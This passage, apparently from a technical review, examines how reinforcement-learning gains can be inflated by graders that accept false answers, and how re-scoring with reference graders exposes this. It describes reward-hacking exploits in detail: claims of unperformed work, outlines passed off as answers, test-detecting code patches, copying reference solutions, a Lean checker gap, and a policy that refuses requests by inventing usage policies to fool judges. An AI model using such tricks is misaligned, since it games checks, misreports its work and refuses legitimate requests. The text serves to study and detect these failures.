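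Changing only the judge would not have revealed the loss, because scores on the coverage criteria improved even with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Under those criteria, an answer could make up for a missed emergency with easy points for other advice. Gupta and Joshi distinguish errors in applying a standard from errors in the standard itself, and point out that a better judge fixes only the first kind. An evaluation that reuses the training checklist can therefore share its faults, however good the new judge is.

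### The case for sharing a grader

Scores from different graders are hard to compare. Gupta and Joshi report that the same training method scores differently across papers that use different evaluation graders. Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-tested published models with the same grader, the same family of prompts and matched sampling. One 1.5-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA had a published score of 48.0% on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, but scored 39.3% in the re-test. Its score on AMC-23, a school competition, rose from 79.3% to 85.7%. Other things differed besides the grader, so these gaps don't measure the grader's effect alone.

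This is a good argument for scoring all models with one grader, but that grader doesn't have to be one used in training. Scores aren't comparable if each project reports them from its own training grader. If every project uses the grader that one of the models was trained with, that model has an advantage.

A more serious objection to a separate grader is that it may not handle the policy's answer format. When Xin submitted correct answers inside boxes, acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 75.1% across the four graders, because some of them aren't designed to extract boxed answers. A policy that had learned to box its answers could score close to zero with such a grader even if every answer was correct.

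Fetanat found an equally large effect in code. The prompts for the MBPP exercises didn't give the name of the function that the tests call, so a correct program with another name failed. When the name was added, the share of exercises that an untrained Qwen model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 12.5% to 79.4%. Fetanat had initially attributed the gap between the tests and a more generous language-model judge to the judge being too lenient, but later withdrew that explanation. Scoring with the training grader avoids such failures because the policy has already adapted to its format.

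The cost of a second grader also matters, particularly if it is a large language model or a much longer set of tests. But the second grader doesn't have to mark every answer. The GPT-4o check in Huang and colleagues' runs, for example, covered only a sample of the training problems.

Using the same grader for training and testing may also do no harm. Fetanat trained seven models on mathematics, each with one of five graders as the reward, and then scored each model's held-out answers with all five. Three graders were rule-based programs and two were language models. Each model gave 32 answers per problem, and a problem counted as solved if the grader accepted any of them. Every model gained between 28 and 33 points under every grader, and the five estimates for each model differed by at most 1.1 points. The training grader gave the largest gain for only one of the seven models.

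The objections to a separate grader are reasons to keep the training grader's score, but a project can report a second score beside it. Singh and colleagues reported both, and noticed from the second score that some policies had stopped using boxes. If the two scores differ, someone has to read the disputed answers to find out whether the cause is format or error. If they agree, as in Fetanat's mathematics runs, the gain is more credible, though an error that both graders share could still inflate it.

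## Re-scoring saved answers problem by problem

To find out how much of a gain is false, a researcher can do a grader swap, which means saving the answers that an early and a late checkpoint gave to the same held-out problems and marking them all again with a more trusted grader. The swap uses two checkpoints because a gap between the graders' scores on only one may have existed before training. It needs no further training, and because both graders mark the same answers, any difference in their scores comes from the graders.

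### The procedure

1. Save the full text of the answers from both checkpoints, using the same problems, prompt and sampling settings, with several answers per problem.
2. Score every answer with the training grader and the reference grader. Record a failure to reach a verdict separately from a rejection.
3. For each problem and checkpoint, count the answers that both graders accept, that only the training grader accepts, that only the reference grader accepts, and that both reject.
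4. Read the disputed answers by hand, along with a random sample of the answers that both graders accept.
5. Compare the gains on exposed and unexposed problems, on hard and easy ones, and on different types of answer.

An answer that only the training grader accepts may be a false acceptance. Closer inspection may show that the grader was right to accept it, as it did for about half of Zhang's programs.

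The groups in the last step should come from data other than the answers being re-scored. If a researcher labels a problem exposed because the late checkpoint gave a wrong answer that passed the verifier, true accuracy on the exposed problems will be zero by definition. An audit before training, like Zhang's 16 samples per exercise, avoids this. Likewise, the success rates used to sort problems by difficulty should come from a separate batch of early answers.

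### The 1,000-problem example, re-scored

In the 1,000-problem example, a perfect reference grader would disagree with the training grader about 20 early answers and 100 late ones. Someone could read those 120 answers and confirm that eight of the 14 points gained are false.

A reference grader that is too strict can make this comparison misleading. Suppose it accepts every correct early answer but rejects 10% of the correct late ones, because training changed how the policy writes its answers. It then accepts 600 early answers but only 594 of the 660 correct late ones, so a true gain of 6 points looks like a loss of 0.6 points. The two graders give different verdicts on 166 late answers, 66 of which are correct.

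Real graders can be much stricter than that. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, tested a data-analysis system on 153 questions with numerical answers. A reviewer read every transcript and found 72 correct answers. A strict grader that relied on the last number in the output accepted 19 of these (26%). It accepted 62 (86%) when it first searched for the passage most relevant to the question, and adding a language model as a second judge raised the total to 70 (97%). No version accepted a wrong answer, so an auditor who looked only for false acceptances would have found no errors in any of the three. Gupta and Joshi cite a much larger audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% of which were correct.

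Hand inspection also produces errors. When Zheng and Hsu's reviewer relied on excerpts of up to 100 characters, the verdict matched the final one in only 136 of the 153 cases. The reviewer could also see the automatic grades at that stage. Reading whole answers without knowing which grader accepted them or which checkpoint wrote them would be safer.

### How many accepted answers to read

Reading only disputed answers won't reveal an exploit that both graders accept, which is why the procedure includes a random sample of the others. If an exploit makes up a share p of the accepted answers, the chance that n randomly chosen ones include at least one example is

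1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an exploit in 5% of accepted answers, 58 answers give a 94.9% chance and 59 give 95.2%. The number rises quickly for rarer exploits:

| Share of accepted answers that use the exploit | Answers to read for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If a check of 59 answers finds nothing wrong, an exploit could therefore still affect up to 5% of answers. A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the upper limit at about 3/n when n checks find no errors. Zheng and Hsu used it for the 70 answers that their most lenient grader accepted. None was wrong, but the true error rate among accepted answers could still be as high as about 4%.

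In the 1,000-problem example, 100 of the 760 accepted late answers are false, so a sample of 59 would almost certainly include some. But it would give only a rough estimate of their share. If three of the 59 were false, the 95% interval for the share would run from about 1% to 14%. A single odd answer may also look like an accident, so the reader may want a sample large enough to show several. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least three examples of an exploit found in 5% of accepted answers, the reader needs to sample 124.

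These figures hold only if the reader recognises the exploit and draws at random from all the accepted answers. If the 59 answers came from only eight problems, they would provide little evidence about an exploit that works on a few other problems.

### Separating real changes from chance

Random sampling can change a policy's answer to a problem from right to wrong even when its ability hasn't changed. Suppose it solves a problem half the time at both checkpoints. With one saved answer from each, the problem will appear newly solved a quarter of the time and newly lost another quarter. Two hundred such problems would produce about 50 gains and 50 losses. These mostly cancel in the average, but in a problem-by-problem table they look like real changes in ability. Saving several answers per problem lets a researcher compare success rates instead.

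The uncertainty in a gain should be calculated from the change on each problem. If each checkpoint gives one answer to n problems, with c newly solved and b newly lost, the standard error of the gain is

√(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

In the example, the policy newly solves 90 problems and loses 30, so the standard error is 1.08 percentage points and the 95% interval for the true gain is 3.9 to 8.1 points. Treating the checkpoints as two unrelated tests would widen the interval to between 1.8 and 10.2 points. Eighty problems pick up a false acceptance and none lose one, so the same formula gives an interval of 6.3 to 9.7 points for the 8-point false gain.

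Even a paired comparison may not settle whether a modest gain is real. In *HPFA* (2026), a model reviewed its own answers to the 500 problems in MATH-500. After one round of review, it had a net gain of 12 correct answers, or 2.4 points. McNemar's test, which considers only the problems whose verdict changed, gave a p-value of 0.14, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven.

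Extra answers to the same problems don't count as extra problems. If each of 1,000 problems has eight answers, a researcher should average the eight scores for each problem and then calculate the confidence interval from the 1,000 averages. Treating the 8,000 answers as independent would usually make the result look more certain than it is.

### Problems gained and lost

It is normal for some answers to change between right and wrong even without an exploit. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 256 medical questions and tested it on four other tasks. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy changed by only 0.05 points. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) plots gains and unrecovered losses during reinforcement learning as separate curves, which also shows when the losses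 occur.

*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) examined this turnover by difficulty. The researchers drew 64 answers to each of 700 validation problems before and after GRPO, and grouped the problems by the model's initial success rate. GRPO raised the success rate above 80% on 119 of the 292 problems that the model had initially solved at least once but no more than half the time. Declines were most common on problems it had initially solved up to 10% of the time. Even among problems it had initially solved more than 90% of the time, success rates fell on 12.6%, although average accuracy in that group stayed nearly perfect.

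The study counts any drop as a decline, even from two successes in 64 attempts to one, so chance could explain many of the declines on the hardest problems. Suppose a model's success rate on a problem is 3% both before and after training. If it solves the problem at least once in 64 attempts before training, there is about a 46% chance that it will score lower in 64 attempts after training.

Chance can also make a repair look successful. In *One to More, More to One* (2026), researchers trained software engineering agents on three categories of task. Average scores rose modestly in each category, but success rates on many individual training tasks fell. The researchers then included some of those tasks in a further round of fine-tuning, and 77% to 82% of these recovered, depending on the category. They warn that they are comparing two sampled estimates of each task's success rate. Tasks selected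 for a low second estimate would tend to score higher on a third, even without any repair. Drawing another batch of answers from the unrepaired model would show how much of the recovery is due to chance.

Losses on unexposed problems are therefore a useful comparison in a search for exploits. In the 1,000-problem example, the policy loses 30 of the 100 exposed problems and none of the other 900. If it had lost problems at a similar rate in both groups, ordinary forgetting would be a plausible explanation.

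### Gains that come from the answer's format

Grouping answers by form can show that one change accounts for most of a gain. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) compared released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, on multiple-choice questions outside the subjects they had trained on. The earlier models stated most of their answers in running text, and the trained ones put most of theirs in a box. When the researchers re-scored the same outputs with a single extractor that could find both, they found that 82% of the reported gain came from format. That figure covers only comparisons with a clearly positive gain, and including every comparison with a nonzero gain lowers it to 75%.

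The measured gain depended heavily on the choice of extractor. On identical outputs, the largest and smallest gains measured with the extractors in standard testing software differed by a median of 15 points. These results come from 7-billion-parameter models. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from format, so the 82% figure shouldn't be used to discount other models' scores.

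*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found a similar effect in mathematics. After GRPO training on GSM8K's school-level problems, a model's score on MATH-500 rose by 13 points under a strict grader but only 3 under a lenient one. Most of the gain under the strict grader came from the model using its new answer format on the harder problems.

When a policy learns a required format, the training grader shows a large gain and the reference grader a small one, so the totals alone look just like those of an exploit. The counts in step 3 can distinguish the two cases, because an exploit increases the number of answers that only the training grader accepts, while learning the format reduces the number that only the reference grader accepts.

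### A panel of three judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, reports the most detailed re-scoring of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer open-ended medical and science questions. Each question has its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X". A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

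In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) re-marked the answers to 300 test questions. The panel's verdicts did not affect training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

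To measure exploitation, the researchers asked how many of the criteria that the policy had just started to satisfy were false. For criterion k of question i, let

- wᵢₖ be its weight,
- Nᵢₖ be 1 if the training judge accepts it now but rejected it at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise,
- Jᵢₖ be 1 if all three panel members reject it now, and 0 otherwise.

The exploitation rate is then

sum of wᵢₖNᵢₖJᵢₖ / sum of wᵢₖNᵢₖ

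Suppose three criteria with weights 10, 6 and 4 are newly credited. All three panel members accept the first and reject the second, but disagree about the third. The rate is 6/20, or 30%, because a split vote doesn't count as a rejection.

| | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: exploitation rate | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science: exploitation rate | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
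| HealthBench score at the start | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| HealthBench score at its best | 29.3 (step 200) | 31.9 (step 350) |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Medical runs with larger policies (14 and 32 billion parameters) also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the effect wasn't limited to small models.

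The HealthBench scores are a more independent check because physicians wrote the criteria and a different model, GPT-4.1, marked the answers. They cover only the two medical runs. After step 200, the policy trained with the weak judge lost some of its gain: 25% according to the paper, but 19% when calculated from its published scores. It still finished 6.3 points above the untrained model, which means much of what it learned was useful. Each configuration was trained only once.

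The researchers also used language models to classify 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge had accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, it had credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it had accepted a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were similar for both judges and barely changed during training.

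Running three judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no judges. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. Under the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. The method requires a rubric, so it isn't clear how it would apply to a problem with a single reference answer.

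### What the rate of new false credits misses

As the 1,000-problem example showed, a rate based on newly credited items leaves out false answers on problems where the grader had also accepted the earlier answer. The rate can also rise while the number of new false credits stays the same. For example, if the policy earns 100 genuine new credits and 64 false ones between two checkpoints early in training, the rate is 39%. If it later earns 34 genuine ones and another 64 false ones, the rate rises to 65%, but only because the policy has run out of easy genuine improvements. Random changes in wording also affect the rate, because borderline criteria can pass at one checkpoint and fail at the next even if the policy has stopped learning. The widening gap between the training reward and the panel's score is therefore better evidence that false credits accumulated.

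When the panel scores with the rubric, it can't detect damage that the rubric doesn't cover. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

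### Judges that make the same mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds, because they count a credit as false only if all three judges reject it. The rates are lower bounds only if the judges rarely make the same mistake.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that language models used as judges often make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine gave the same label, it was right only 90.9% of the time.

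Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18 votes, and three would be worth about 1.7. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings, and judges' errors may overlap less when they check clearer facts. But the panel was only 0.2 points more accurate than its best member, so adding another model may help less than having a person read a sample.

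Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, and the strong training judge scored 80. The panel therefore agreed with the experts no more closely than the judge it was checking. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may be the panel's mistakes. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, so the evidence against it is stronger.

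### A correlation hidden by difficulty

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether answers that met more criteria contained more false statements. The association was positive when they compared answers to the same question at different checkpoints. It was absent or negative when they pooled all their questions and checkpoints, and that result alone would suggest that meeting more criteria does no harm.

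A small invented example shows how this can happen:

| | Criteria met, early → late | False statements, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 60% → 70% | 1 → 2 |
| Hard question | 20% → 30% | 5 → 6 |

On each question, the answer that meets more criteria also has more false statements. Pooling the four answers reverses this relationship, an example of Simpson's paradox. The correlation between criteria met and false statements becomes −0.88 because the answers to the hard question meet fewer criteria and have more false statements.

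To correct for difficulty, the researchers subtracted each question's average across checkpoints from its values. In the example, both questions then go from 5 points below average to 5 above on criteria met, and from half a false statement below average to half above, so the correlation becomes +1. In the real data it was a weak +0.18. The share of statements that were false had almost no association with the criteria met (−0.03). The answers had more false statements mainly because they contained more statements. The correction can't establish the cause, since anything else that changed steadily during training would be correlated too.

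Pooling exposed and unexposed problems can mislead in the same way. If the exposed problems happen to be easy, false acceptances may seem to go with high true accuracy, even if the policy solves fewer of those problems as it learns the exploit. Comparing each problem's results at the early and late checkpoints avoids this error.

### Regrading only the suspicious answers

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs fewer resources, giving the same judge stricter instructions. They compared two ways to prepare a model for reinforcement learning on science questions with rubrics. One version imitated complete answers from a larger teacher model that could see the rubric. The other wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Both then trained with rewards from Qwen3-32B.

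After 600 steps, the version that had imitated complete answers often wrote that it had done work it had not done. When asked for a physics derivation, for example, it described what a derivation would contain and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks but gave only 0.648 to an answer from the other version that contained formulas.

The researchers searched the saved answers for phrases of this kind and regraded the matches. The judge now had to ignore claims of success and quote the text that met each content criterion:

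| Preparation | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating complete answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Learning from word probabilities | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The large drop is convincing because only the instructions changed, while the answers and the judge stayed the same. The small drop is much weaker evidence that the other version was sound. Only 1.7% of that version's answers were flagged, and the rest kept their original scores whatever they contained. Even if every flagged answer had fallen from 1 to 0, the average would have dropped by only 0.017.

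A search for known phrases will also miss a new exploit. In another run, the researchers stopped telling the teacher to maximise its score. The resulting policy learned to write outlines, with instructions such as "Discuss the performance implications" in place of the discussion. A new rule flagged 42.6% of its answers, and regrading them lowered the average from 0.677 to 0.362. Reading accepted answers at random doesn't require knowing what to search for. If 42.6% of the accepted answers were outlines, a random sample of five would have a 94% chance of including at least one.

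Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini grade every answer on held-out science questions under strict instructions. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the version that learned from word probabilities led only 0.829 to 0.815. GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, so it may have missed unsupported claims that Qwen3-32B caught. The scores also come from different sets of answers, so the judge may not fully explain the difference.

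### Answers that also fool the reference grader

Re-scoring fails if the policy learns an exploit that works on both graders. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and to label training examples for smaller judges. They then trained policies to follow open-ended instructions, using the smaller judges' scores as the reward. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring, while others scored directly.

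With the judges that scored directly, the training reward rose while the reference score eventually fell, as expected if the reference judge could detect the exploit. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose, so swapping graders would have made those policies look like real improvements. But one of them, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then declare the refusal appropriate.

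This also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. In the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the policy won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models.

The training and reference judges were closely related. The reasoning judges had been trained to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores, which Liu and colleagues found was essential to the judges' success. This may have given them the same weaknesses, but it doesn't explain why the answers also fooled GPT-4.1. After seeing manipulative answers in early tests, the researchers had already added a rule against them to the judges' prompt. They discovered the new strategy by reading the policies' answers.

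## Evidence from released models and public benchmark submissions

Companies usually publish neither the checkpoints of a commercial model nor the training grader, so outsiders can rarely compare an early checkpoint with a late one. They can still re-score the answers of a finished model, or the solutions that developers submit to public benchmarks.

### Rules about trains and lists of trains

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave 14 language models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to give a short rule that explains the labels. In the paper's small example, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A good answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car.

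The usual grader checks only whether an answer gives every train the right label, so it accepts a list of labels such as "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound", which contains no rule.

To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues grade each answer again on the same puzzle with new names. They rename the trains t1 and t2, rename the cars too, and keep the colors. The red-car rule still produces the right labels, but the list fails because it refers to trains that are no longer in the puzzle. An answer that passes with the old names and fails with the new ones is a "shortcut". This grader swap needs only the final answer, so it works on commercial models.

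Some shortcuts look like rules, such as one GPT-5 answer that a train is eastbound if it has any car from a list of individually named cars. Helff and colleagues see this as a sign that training may encourage models to hide shortcuts. But the puzzle asks for a rule, so the model may just have put its list into the required form.

The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty, and each model answered each puzzle once. Adding the shortcuts to the accuracy under the renaming test gives the score under the label grader:

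| Model | Label grader | Renaming test | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 82% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 88% | 80% | 83 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 71% | 68% | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84% | 47% | 368 |
| GPT-5 chat | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 40% | 39% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B, 8B, 3B | 47%, 41%, 34% | the same | 0 |
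| GPT-4.5 | 41% | 41% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 Turbo | 32%, 28%, 29% | the same | 0 |

GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, scores higher than GPT-5 on the label grader. Its score drops by 37 points under the renaming test, to the level of the largest Ministral model. On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5-nano found a real rule for about 3% and passed another 74% by giving a list instead.

Shortcuts were far more common on hard puzzles. The paper reports 40 in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. But nearly three-quarters of the shortcuts came from GPT-5-nano, so these totals mostly reflect that model's behavior.

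GPT-5-mini is more informative because Helff and colleagues ran it at three settings of reasoning effort, which control how much it works on a puzzle before answering. The paper reports 0, 32 and 84 shortcuts as effort rises (its table adds up to 83 for the last). Between low and high effort, the score under the label grader rose by 33 points, about 25 of them real and 8 false. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, 24 of the 60 points gained were false. These gains came from more effort at answering time rather than further training, but the average score still didn't show that some of them were false.

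A model that fails to find a rule doesn't necessarily produce a shortcut. At low effort, GPT-5-mini failed on more than 90% of the hardest puzzles and never passed the grader with a list. GPT-5 failed on half of them and passed with a list once.

### Whether RLVR is responsible

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. They found none in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or the Ministral models, which they classify as trained without RLVR. The differences between model families are only weak evidence for this conclusion.

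The paper only presumes how the OpenAI models were trained. Two of the three OLMo models produced no shortcuts despite having RLVR training. GPT-5-mini at low effort also produced none, though it presumably had the same training as at high effort. The families also differ in other ways that could matter. GPT-4o wrote about 0.3 million tokens over the whole benchmark, compared with 13.1 million for GPT-5-mini at high effort. Only 47% to 61% of the Ministral models' answers had valid syntax, so these models had fewer chances to get any answer, whether a rule or a list, past the grader.

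OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B are a closer comparison because, according to Helff and colleagues, they had the same training setup but the later model had more RLVR. Shortcuts rose from 0 to 13 in 1,000, which fits the idea that longer training encourages them. But 13 is not many, and accuracy on the easiest quarter of the puzzles also fell from 99% to 81%, so the models differ in more than their use of shortcuts.

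The paper's best causal evidence comes from two training runs that Helff and colleagues started from the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 checkpoint. Each ran for about 500 steps, one with the label grader as the reward and the other with the renaming test. In the first run, the two graders' scores rose together until about step 250. The label grader's score then kept rising while the renaming test's score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed close to zero.

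There was only one run for each grader, so the timing could easily vary, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance. A grader that checks only labels can evidently teach a model to list trains. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained GPT-5-nano with such a grader. The model could have learned from other tasks to produce answers that pass the likely check, or it could list trains when it fails to find a rule.

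### Wrong patches that pass software tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks based on real bug reports from Python projects. A model gets the project's code and the report and writes a patch, which counts as correct if it passes the task's tests. OpenAI had 93 developers screen the tasks for tests that were too specific or unrelated to the bug, as *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains, but that screening does little about tests that are too weak.

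Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, searched 49 of the tasks for wrong patches that pass the tests. For each task, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, was given the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the project's own fix, and it proposed up to three patches meant to pass without solving the problem.

A patch that its author meant to be wrong may pass because it is in fact correct. Rajan therefore compared each passing patch with the project's fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan counted a task as exposed if a passing patch behaved differently from the fix on at least one input.

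Of 127 patches, 25 passed, on 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, the only patches that passed were the real fix, so 11 tasks (22.4%) were exposed. One of the wrong patches checked whether either of two test functions was calling the code and changed its behavior if so. Another set security options only for the exact file names that appear in the test. Rajan's first version, from June 2026, counted the three tasks with only real fixes as exposed and reported 28.6%. Zhang and Gupta and Joshi both cite figures from that version.

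The rate depends heavily on the attacker:

| Attacker | Exposed tasks | Exposed on an input that the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch that differs from the project's fix only on other inputs may be a valid alternative. The last row is closest to training, where the model doesn't see the fix. In that row, 28 of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing patches matched the project's fix by accident.

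On R2E-Gym, a collection of software tasks made for training, between 2 and 4 of the 16 usable tasks were exposed. Two are uncertain because the patches that passed may have been the real fix, and Rajan had saved only excerpts of them, so couldn't run them. Both samples are small, and the 49 SWE-bench tasks come from only two of that benchmark's 12 projects.

### What 134 submissions show

Exposed tasks inflate a model's score only if the model submits wrong patches for them. Rajan collected the published results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. On average, the submissions passed 63.5% of the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had exposed in its first run and 25.7% of the other tasks.

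Rated difficulty does not fully explain the gap. SWE-bench Verified includes human ratings of difficulty, and a gap of 28.6 points remained when only tasks with the same rating were compared. The gap was positive for 130 of the 134 submissions, but this agreement is weak evidence about the tasks because every submission attempted the same 49 exposed ones. Rajan therefore drew 2,000 random sets of tasks with the same mix of ratings as the exposed tasks, and at most one set showed a gap that large.

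But the ratings don't capture everything that makes a task hard to pass. Sonnet 5.5 can expose a task only if it gets some patch through the tests, so the tasks that nobody can pass all end up in the unexposed group. Sonnet 5.5 got a patch through on 32 tasks, including all 28 exposed ones. Splitting the tasks by whether it had passed them gives a gap of 27.1 points, nearly as large as the gap between exposed and unexposed tasks. When Rajan also matched the random sets to the exposed tasks on whether Sonnet 5.5 had passed them, 9% of the sets had a gap at least as large as the real one.

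Pooling three runs of the attacker gives a clearer result. Only 1.4% of the matched random sets did as well as the 29 tasks exposed in at least two runs. Weak tests may therefore raise pass rates somewhat, but most of the gap exists because some tasks are easier to pass by any means. The data can't separate these two effects much further, because only four of the 39 tasks the attacker ever passed were never exposed.

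Even a gap that difficulty couldn't explain wouldn't prove that the submitted patches were wrong, because correct patches pass weak tests too. That requires examining the patches themselves. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, or about 20%, failed once the tests were strengthened.

Two audits of DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, produced one much lower count and one much higher. Rajan ran 1,344 passing patches from five leading models against the reference solutions. Of these, 542 behaved differently from the reference solutions on something the instructions require, but the language models that reviewed the differences confirmed only 12 patches as wrong, or 0.9% of the total. The other audit, which Rajan cites, rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined. The audits used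 different models and standards of proof, and Rajan calls the lower figure a lower bound. The estimates differ by a factor of nearly fifty, so the true share is very uncertain.

Any re-scoring would miss some false successes because the answers are correct, whether the model copied them or recalled them from a leak. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that a frontier model copied the reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With access to GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

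### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests in the same benchmarks also reject correct solutions, which lowers scores. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4% rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked tasks that models solved inconsistently, so the rate for all 500 tasks is probably lower. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, a training collection, and judged that 1,091 of them (48%) had tests that reject a valid alternative fix. The auditing models had to support each of these judgments by writing such a fix and showing that it failed the tests.

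Stricter tests can introduce new errors, such as rejecting correct patches. When researchers strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a manual check found 53 tasks whose new tests required behavior specific to the reference patch. The researchers revised or removed those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the project's own fix. In one run, a judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight exposed tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

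Some of the 2,184 patches that the strengthened tests rejected may therefore have been correct.

### Thirteen extra proofs

A fault in proof-checking software led to an unusually well-documented correction. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) trained models with GRPO to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and used that check as the reward. The largest model, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an American university competition. That was a record at the time, but by August 2026 Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had solved all 672 problems in the current collection.

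Surprisingly, a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, appeared to solve 13 problems that the large one had missed. Ren and colleagues raised their total from 49 to 62 and described the result under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". They noted that the small model often used the function Cardinal.toNat, which didn't appear in the large model's proofs.

The published scores were already a little odd, because the small model solved 23 PutnamBench problems and the large one only 16 when neither wrote out its reasoning first. On ProofNet, a set of textbook problems, the large model led as expected, by 31.2% to 24.7%.

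Jiang (2025) started a Lean forum thread, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, on 30 April. The next day, a reader pointed out that both of the small model's proofs in the paper's appendix relied on "apply?", a command that searches for a useful next step. If the command finds none, it leaves a gap in the proof, and Lean normally prints a warning. In the old version of Lean that DeepSeek used, a failed search could suppress the warning if the proof also contained certain expressions, including some with Cardinal.toNat. Lean then never added the theorem to its records, so its core checker never examined the proof. A developer of the previous DeepSeek prover wrote in the thread that its checks had relied on Lean's warnings, and that the new prover's should work the same way.

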